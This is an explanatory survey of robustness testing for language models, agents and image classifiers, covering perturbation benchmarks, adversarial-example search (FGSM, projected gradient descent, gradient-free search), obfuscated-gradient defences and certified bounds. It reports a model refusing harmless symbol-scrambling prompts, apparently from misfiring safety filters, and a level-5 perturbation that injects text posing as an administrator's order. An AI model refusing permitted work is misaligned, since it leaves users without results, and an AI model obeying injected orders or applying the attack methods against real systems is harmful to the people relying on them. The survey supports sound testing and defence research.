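*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed invariance tests for language models as part of a testing method called CheckList. Each test either passes or fails. Later work measured how much accuracy could change. According to Golsefid's review, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the format of a prompt, the text given to a model, could shift accuracy on one task by up to 76 percentage points. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates for generating new versions. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't.

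Both figures are the largest effects found, not typical ones, and they come from models that are now old. Golsefid's main objection is that most such studies apply each perturbation at only one strength, so they can't show how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows.

### A graded test with seven families

Golsefid started from the same 100 problems as *GSM-Symbolic* and applied seven families of perturbation at five severity levels. Six families keep the answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, format, irrelevant context, padding with inessential detail, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable. For most families, a program assigns the level based on how much of the text changed, so a version intended as level 3 counts as level 2 if it changed only enough for level 2.

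The magnitude of a perturbation is

$$m_i = 1 - \frac{2M_i}{T_i},$$

where $M_i$ is the number of matching characters and $T_i$ is the combined length of the original and perturbed texts. With $c_i$ as the score for the answer, normally 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, Golsefid defines

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Suppose a model answers correctly when 10% of the text changes and wrongly when 40% changes. Its accuracy is 50%, but its Stability is $0.1/(0.1+0.4)$, or 20%. Stability is accuracy weighted by the size of each change. It doesn't measure how much the output changes, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version scores zero. The weights depend on how many characters change, not on difficulty. Doubling a problem's length by adding text at the end gives a magnitude of one third, while inserting the word "not" gives a magnitude close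 to zero.

The Collapse Point is the lowest severity level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \min\{k : \mathrm{acc}(L_k) < 0.8\,\mathrm{acc}(L_0)\}.$$

For a model with an original accuracy of 0.98, the threshold is 0.784.

Golsefid tested o4-mini (a reasoning model from OpenAI), Google's gemini-2.5-flash, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Microsoft's small open-weight phi4-mini.

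| | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original problems | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, level 5, all families | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Stability, paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Stability, typing errors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Stability, format | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Stability, irrelevant context | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
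| Stability, padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Stability, conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Stability, unanswerable questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Collapse Point, conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The two strongest models never collapsed under paraphrase, typing errors, format changes, irrelevant context or padding. gpt-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 under irrelevant context, and phi4-mini collapsed at level 2 under typing errors. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions. At level 5 of the conflicting instructions, the added text is made to look like an order from an administrator, and Golsefid still counts only the original answer as correct. Whether a model should obey such text depends on policy, so a failure there isn't comparable to misreading a typing error.

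### The drop at level 5

Most of the fall from 0.98 to 0.65 probably comes from differences between kinds of question rather than from the strength of the perturbation. The five "levels" of the unanswerable family are different kinds of question, in an order that Golsefid chose. Level 1 leaves out essential information, and the models scored 0.92 to 0.95 on it. Level 5 contains an impossible premise, such as Ana giving away 50 of her 36 pencils, and three of the models scored only 0.07 or 0.08 on it, usually because they did the arithmetic and returned a number. If Golsefid had made impossible premises level 1, much of the drop would have appeared at the start of the curve.

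This explanation does not work for phi4-mini. It scored 0.47 on impossible premises and 0.41 on level 5 as a whole, so it must have averaged below 0.41 on the other level-5 tests. Its decline comes from the other families. Conflicting instructions also contributed to the declines of o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash.

The study covers one kind of task and models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own. The prompt told every model to return a final number, which may have discouraged some from rejecting an impossible question, although it did not stop them from declining when information was missing.

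### Separating perturbation from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, independently on each run. The probability that two runs of the identical prompt include one right and one wrong answer is

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

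If a tester runs the original once and a perturbed version once, the two results will differ in 18% of such pairs even if the perturbation has no effect. Average accuracy is affected less, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel out. But if the tester keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly the first time, about 10% will fail on the next run by chance alone.

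Repeated runs make a correction possible. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer to the original prompt and $q$ the probability for the perturbed one. The probability that one run of each will disagree is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \bigl[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\bigr] + (p-q)^2.$$

The part in square brackets is the average disagreement between two runs of the same prompt. The tester can measure it by repeating each prompt, and then subtract it. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.6, the two prompts disagree 42% of the time. Chance accounts for 33 of those percentage points, and the perturbation adds 9.

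Five runs are too few to measure the effect of a perturbation on a single question. If a model is right 90% of the time on both the original and the perturbed version, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. With 100 runs of each, it is about 4 points. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives an example in which expert edits that preserved the answer lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B on one olympiad problem from 70% to 20%. A drop of that size would be weak evidence of an effect with ten runs of each version, but very strong evidence with 100.

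Many studies don't repeat their perturbed runs. Golsefid ran each original problem three times but each perturbed version once. Romanou and colleagues used a single run throughout. They define brittleness as the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that is between wordings of the same question rather than between questions. Brittleness was roughly half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, a model that answered every question correctly 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would get a brittleness score close to 100% if the test used many wordings. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that one run can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs, and they treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

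Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this wherever the model allowed it and ran every task five times. Models still often succeeded on some runs of the same task and failed on others, and they mention rounding in the calculations and changes in server load as possible causes. Their consistency score for a task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. A true success rate of 90% corresponds to a score of 0.64, but with only five runs the formula gives 0.71 on average, somewhat overstating consistency.

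### Isolated failures and failure regions

When a tester finds a prompt that makes a model fail, perturbing the prompt shows whether the failure depends on its exact wording. If the model fails on 60 of 100 runs with the original prompt but on only 2 of 100 with paraphrases, the failure is isolated. If it fails on 55 of the runs with paraphrases, the prompt lies in a failure region, and many other wordings could trigger the same fault.

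Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, used this method on failures they attribute to accidental patterns in training data. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect, then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. The researchers built a search tool called SURF to find such cases. One language model writes prompts with randomly chosen attributes, such as technical vocabulary or a demand for a short answer, and another scores the tested model's responses for a particular fault. Each round favours the attributes that appeared in the worst cases so far.

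They then took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variants of each, and collected 100 responses to every variant. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. If many of the prompts had caused failures only in their exact wording, the average would have fallen much further.

The experiment does not show how large the regions are, because the variants kept the substance of the original prompt. Like results on hand-picked cases, these failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Estimating those rates would require a sample of ordinary use or a forecast of rare outputs. Murray and colleagues found likely causes for many failures in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data.

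### Errors inside a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and a tester can perturb those steps instead of the question. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly solved school problems to finish. They used 100 problems for each type of change and ran every model with both the correct and the altered steps.

| Change to the partial solution | Mean accuracy, correct steps | Mean accuracy, altered steps |
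|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Needless extra detail | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Wrong equations lowered accuracy the most, mainly in small models. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. In one problem, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the wrong total and answered 27 instead of 28, so the inserted error of 2 became a final error of 1. A later multiplication would have enlarged the error. Accuracy is the same whether the final error is small or large, so a tester should also record its size.

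The results for units are less reliable. As Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, many questions do not specify a unit, so an answer in seconds may be as good as one in minutes. Their significance marks are also hard to interpret, because they mark a 7-point loss by Gemma 3 4B under false claims as significant but not a 35-point loss by Llama 3.1 8B under wrong equations. The testers supplied the faulty steps, so the experiment measures how a model treats flawed work it is given, not how well it recovers from its own mistakes.

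### Scrambled problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used changes that a program can reverse exactly, so there were no paraphrases to check. They scrambled problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or mixing two problems word by word. When a scramble needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule. The researchers ran each problem 8 times on commercial models and 16 times on open-weight ones.

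Accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Small differences in layout could have a large effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attacks. A refusal scores zero, like a wrong answer, but it has different consequences for someone relying on the result.

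The scrambled text keeps all the original information, but the model has to decode it before doing any mathematics, so a failure may come from either task. In a separate experiment, models therefore had to solve several unscrambled problems in a row, and only the last one counted. All the open-weight models did worse on the last problem as the sequence grew, so decoding was not their only difficulty.

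### Old weaknesses in newer models

Comparing the 76-point format effect with recent results would be misleading, because the tasks and changes differ. *Brittlebench* allows a fairer comparison because it runs old and new models on the same tests. The table gives the loss in percentage points under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrase |
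|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Models have become much less sensitive to stray spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt, but they are almost as sensitive as before to word-level changes, such as typing errors. These figures probably exaggerate the typical loss, because the worst of several noisy results tends to be worse than its true value.

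*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 95% to 79% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and from 88% to 77% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. In thinking mode, the model lost an average of 14.7 points, the most of any frontier model tested. Romanou and colleagues found instead that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss, from 2.8 points to 2.4. The GPT-5.4 results come from 100 questions per task, so it is unclear whether reasoning helps.

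### Agents with failing tools and reworded tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Testers can perturb the user's request, the tool descriptions, or the results the tools return. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), for example, rewords tool descriptions and makes the first tool call return a timeout message.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly will appear to fail on every variant.

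The score for each kind of perturbation is the accuracy with it divided by the accuracy without it, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed with a probability of 20%, and when the names and data formats of the tools changed. Scores were lower when the user's request was reworded. They differed widely between models, and the newest models did only modestly better. Consistency between identical runs has improved little over the two years.

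A tool that fails usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again. If each call independently has a 20% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only 0.8% of the time. But when a tool returns false information, no error message prompts the agent to retry. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) ran 15,456 perturbed cases and found that performance dropped most when it altered what the tools returned, even for models that did well on the original tasks. Its tasks take a single step, so they don't show whether an agent would discover the mistake later.

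In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They perturbed four kinds of input: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, and the tool descriptions. For each kind, they removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted false information, which makes 12 families of perturbation. They applied every family to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves a range of software. The table gives average scores out of 100.

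| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

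All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks after perturbation, which would be very unlikely by chance. The results for individual models are much less certain, because each original score comes from one run of 25 tasks. GLM-5.2 completed four Toolathlon tasks without perturbation, and its relative loss was 56%. If it had completed three, the loss would have been 41%.

In a subset of five models, removing information from the user's request hurt performance on Toolathlon far more than any other perturbation. Like Golsefid's unanswerable questions, this perturbation changes what the agent should do. The agent has to notice that information is missing and ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies it. On APEX-Agents, the perturbations differed less in their effects, and false procedures hurt performance slightly more than the others.

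Xu and colleagues compared different ways of altering the tools for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 for removing a tool and 4 for adding a fake one. This fits the idea that false information is worse than an obvious fault, but the groups were tiny. The losses equal four of 19 episodes, one of 19 and one of 23, respectively.

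A success rate also doesn't measure how much work each success takes. The same model's successful runs used 73% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) on average after perturbation. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after perturbation but had succeeded on the original task. In 27 of them, the written reasoning contained no sign of doubt about any value or conclusion. The agent did not suggest in any of the 30 runs that someone had altered its input. The most common first mistake was to accept a false value and use it in later steps.

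Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the perturbations. The 20 Toolathlon failures came from 84 perturbed versions of seven tasks that the model had completed once. If the model completes such tasks on only about three runs in four, roughly 20 failures would occur even without perturbation. The other 10 failures came from APEX-Agents, where the 41-point drop over 300 runs equals the loss of about 123 full successes. Most of that loss must come from runs that the researchers did not read.

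## Searching for the largest error

Random perturbations rarely come close to the largest error a budget allows, because thousands of small random changes almost never all push the output in the same direction. Testers therefore use optimisation to look for the perturbations that cause the largest errors.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Suppose a linear model gives each input the same positive weight $w$, and the budget lets each input change by up to $\varepsilon$. The score changes most when all $n$ inputs move the full distance in the same direction:

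$$\Delta_{\max} = n w \varepsilon.$$

Now suppose each input changes by an independent random amount, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each amount has a variance of $\varepsilon^2/3$. The variances of independent changes add up, so the standard deviation of the change in the score is

$$\sigma = w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}.$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives

$$\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{3n} = \sqrt{9{,}216} = 96.$$

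The worst change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the typical effect of noise grows only with the square root, because most of the random increases and decreases cancel out. The largest of a million random draws is typically about 5 standard deviations, or a twentieth of the worst change. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent amounts, the chance that a single draw reaches half the worst change is below 1 in $10^{166}$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the worst change is 672 standard deviations instead of 96.

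The ratio is largest when the weights are equal. In general it is $\sqrt{3}\sum_j|w_j|\big/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, which is about 77 for 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero and about 1.7 when a single input dominates.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

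$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l,\quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. The size of the resulting change is an upper limit on the failure distance for that label.

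"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes small perturbations that made AlexNet label a series of different photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. On handwritten digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 made a small network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images.

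Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lay in improbable "pockets" of the input space. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly over small distances, so small changes to many inputs add up as they do in the 3,072-input example. If so, a tester should need only one step:

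$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\bigr).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each input. The method raises every input with a positive slope by $\varepsilon$ and lowers those with a negative slope by the same amount.

Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. They used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, then identified the panda as a gibbon with high confidence, as OpenAI describes in an introduction to the subject.

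The single step also worked on handwritten digits, with a much larger budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate of a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network's error rate reached 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the network on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Training on the adversarial examples themselves, known as adversarial training, reduced the rate to 17.9%, though this includes only the failures that a single step can find.

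### Gradient search step by step

Testers now usually take many small steps. They call the method projected gradient descent, although it climbs the loss. On an image classifier it works as follows:

1. Choose a budget, such as 8 of the 255 brightness levels for each input, and start from a random point within it.
2. Run the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, keeping the model's weights fixed.
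4. Move each input a small step, such as 2 levels, in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project the image back into the budget by returning any input that has left the allowed range to the nearest permitted value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, perhaps 100 times.
7. Restart from other random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

If $\Pi$ stands for the projection and $\alpha$ for the step size, one round is

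$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\bigr).$$

Suppose an input's original value is 120, so the budget allows values from 112 to 128. If the search starts at 120 and the slope stays positive, the input moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. An input that begins at 252 can rise only to 255.

Many steps work better than one because the gradient describes the slope only at the current point. If the loss peaks when an input has risen by 3 levels and then falls, a single step of 8 jumps over the peak. Restarts help because the search can get stuck on a low peak while a higher one lies elsewhere within the budget. These settings are typical of current work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, uses this budget and step size with 100 steps, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness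 via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 20 or 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget.

For a model that predicts prices, the squared loss is highest where the error is largest. A classifier's loss measures how little probability the model gives the correct label, but not how harmful the wrong label would be. A tester concerned about one particular mistake, such as labelling a pedestrian as empty road, can instead look for perturbations that lower the loss for that wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) chose specific wrong labels for their ImageNet tests because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

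### Search without gradients

Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient because their outputs change in jumps, and some testers can see only a model's outputs. In either case, testers can still search by trying perturbations and using the results to choose the next ones.

In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) used a tool called PROBE to search for the largest error. The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot that takes old laptops apart and uses an object detector to find the screws. For each object, the detector returns a box, a label and a confidence score.

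PROBE adds a soft-edged spot of colour to the image. Seven numbers describe the spot: two for its position, one for its radius, one for how gradually it fades, and three for the changes in red, green and blue. The colour changes are at most 48 levels, and the centre of the spot must lie on or near a labelled object. PROBE tries to minimise three quantities at once:

- the detector's average confidence in its correctly labelled detections
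- the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together
- the size of the perturbation, measured as the share of the image it covers times its strength

The search starts with 40 random spots and uses an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, to combine and alter the better ones over 500 generations. One spot beats another only if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. A faint spot that slightly lowers the detector's confidence can therefore survive alongside a strong one that makes the detector fail.

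The researchers compared PROBE with random search on three versions of the detector, giving each method 20,000 evaluations per run. The table shows the share of the resulting spots that caused a failure and the size of those that did.

| Detector's training images | Failures, PROBE | Failures, random search | Size, PROBE | Size, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
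| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| Screws, including fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

PROBE's spots caused failures 2.7 to 6.9 times as often, and the spots that caused them were smaller. The percentages don't measure how often the robot fails in use, because PROBE selected the spots for the damage they did. It also deliberately kept some spots too faint to cause a failure.

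This comparison used images from the detectors' own training data, which probably made the detectors look better than they are. On 25 new images, PROBE's failure shares were higher for all three versions, at 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%.

Isaku and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds: missed objects, wrong labels, misplaced boxes, and conflicting predictions about the same object. Wrong labels were the most common failure in the first two versions, averaging 7.2 and 5.7 per image over the 40 spots. In the version trained with fixtures, misplaced boxes were the most common, at 2.7 per image. Missed objects were rare in all three. The researchers suggest adding the failing images to later training.

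PROBE averages confidence over all objects in an image, so it can understate a severe failure. In an image with ten screws, missing one completely lowers the average about as much as losing a tenth of the confidence on every screw. A tester looking for the largest error would score each spot by the drop in confidence on the object it affects most.

### When a weak search makes a model look robust

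Random search alone would have made the third detector look nearly faultless. On the 25 new images, only 0.7% of random search's spots caused a failure, compared with 15.2% of PROBE's. The largest error any search finds is only a lower limit on the worst-case error. Ruling out a larger error requires a certified bound, which has to be proved.

For classifiers, testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every perturbation the search tries. A better search can only lower this figure. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no search can succeed, because one successful search is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

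A gradient search can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful. Suppose a developer multiplies a classifier's final scores by 1,000 before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change which score is highest, so every label stays the same and every adversarial example still works. But the probability of the predicted label now usually rounds to exactly 1. If that label is correct, the loss and its gradient both round to 0. The search then has no direction to follow, so it stops working and the model wrongly appears robust.

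Athalye and colleagues found similar problems in published work. They examined nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference as able to withstand a tester with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless for the search, which the researchers call obfuscated gradients. New searches defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, and reduced accuracy to 0% for four of them. The two defences without this problem used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

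The repairs were often simple. If a defence rounds the pixel values before classifying the image, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The tester can still round the values but compute the gradient as if rounding had left them unchanged. If a defence alters the image at random, the tester can average the gradient over many such alterations.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a search is too weak:

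- A single step finds more failures than many steps do.
- A search without access to the model's internals does better than one with access.
- Some images survive even when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget does not produce more failures.

Random noise is a useful check but a poor way to find the worst case. A model can pass all five checks and still have failures that the search missed.

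In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, which combines four searches and doesn't require the tester to tune them. Three of the four use gradients, and an image counts as a failure if any search succeeds. On published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than almost all the original papers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists four networks with robust accuracy below 2%, all from papers on robustness.

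AutoAttack can also miss failures, so RobustBench lists AutoAttack's figure alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, with most of the drop coming after 30 restarts of the gradient-free search. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading network, seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers replaced the modification's gradient with an approximation, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse as the most robust model because its comparison uses only AutoAttack's figures.

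### The best robust accuracy so far

The best-known RobustBench ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 for each input. In the table, clean accuracy is accuracy on the unperturbed images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First in the ranking, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

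The leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, mislabels about 6% of the photographs without any perturbation. For another 20%, AutoAttack can turn a correct label into a wrong one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the network was still first. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the lack of progress may partly reflect a lack of new entries.

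Robustness usually costs some clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of exactly the same design and found that the robust ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. The best ordinary model of any design reaches 99.5%, so the leading robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unperturbed photographs. (The ordinary accuracies come from other papers, whose training methods may differ.)

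The robust accuracy also applies only to this kind of budget. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training with a per-input budget gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

### Whether unlikely errors matter

Many users will never meet a worst-case input. If a model's inputs vary only through independent noise, looking for one is largely wasteful, and giving up clean accuracy to guard against one is even harder to justify. No realistic number of uses would make an event with a probability of 1 in $10^{166}$ likely.

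But real disturbances often change many inputs together. In the linear example, all the weights are positive, so the worst perturbation brightens or darkens the whole image, as a passing cloud could. For most trained models, the worst perturbation looks much less natural. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, for the logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, people could not easily see how the pattern related to either digit.

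Even a small probability of a severe error matters when a model is used often enough. If one image in a million causes such an error and a service processes 50 million images a day, it will make about 50 severe errors daily. A search can show that such images exist, but determining how common they are requires a separate estimate of the failure rate.

The objection is weakest when someone wants the model to fail. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that machine learning has traditionally assumed that examples are independent draws from the same distribution. An attacker chooses the input, so its probability under random noise no longer matters. The perturbation can even survive printing. OpenAI describes an adversarial image of a washer that a classifier still labelled as a safe after someone printed it and photographed the printout with a phone. But an attacker needs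 a motive and some control over the input. It is hard to see who would gain from making a robot overlook a screw. A loan applicant might gain from a false form but can change only some of its fields, so a perturbation budget that covers every field would exaggerate the danger.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argue that these errors reveal what a model has learned. They compare classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that looks sound on ordinary data but is fake at unlikely inputs. Szegedy and colleagues' results give this some support, because perturbations made for one network also caused errors in others trained on different images, so the errors are not just accidents of one training run. But Taori and colleagues compared ImageNet models and found that resistance to such perturbations poorly predicts robustness on newly collected photographs.

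## Proving a limit on the error

A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the worst-case error. If a search finds a perturbation that makes a model misprice a house by 60, and a proof rules out any error above 90 within the budget, the worst-case error lies between 60 and 90. A better search can raise the lower figure and a tighter proof can reduce the upper one, and when the two meet, the tester knows the worst-case error exactly.

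For a classifier, the equivalent figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the robust accuracy estimated by a search.

### Interval bounds on a small network

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand:

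$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At the input (1, 0), both units return 1 and the output is 0. Suppose the budget lets each input move by up to 0.5. Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. The input $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and $x_2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ therefore lies between 0 and 2, and so does the difference $x_1 - x_2$.
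3. ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged, because neither contains a negative number.
4. The output is at most 2 − 0 and at least 0 − 2.

This proves that the output stays between −2 and 2, but the true range is −1 to 1. An output of 2 would require the sum to be 2 and the difference to be 0, but the sum is 2 only when $x_1$ is 1.5, and the difference is 0 only when $x_1$ is 0.5. The bound is loose because step 4 combines the two ranges as if they were independent.

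Tracking linear relations removes the looseness. We can write $x_1 = 1 + 0.5e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. The sum is then $1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2$ and the difference is $1 + 0.5e_1 - 0.5e_2$. Subtracting the difference from the sum cancels $e_1$ and leaves $e_2$, so the output lies between −1 and 1. A set of values written in this way is a zonotope, which *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) compares with intervals and other shapes.

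A tester can also keep the intervals and split the range of $x_1$ into equal pieces. Two pieces give an output limit of 1.5, ten give 1.1, and $k$ give $1 + 1/k$. This works well for a network with a few inputs, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create $2^{3072}$ pieces, too many to check.

### When a unit can switch off

Tracking linear relations gave an exact answer only because both units stayed on. With a budget of 1 instead of 0.5, the sum and the difference each range from −1 to 3, so either unit may switch off. The true output range is then −2 to 2, but intervals give −3 to 3.

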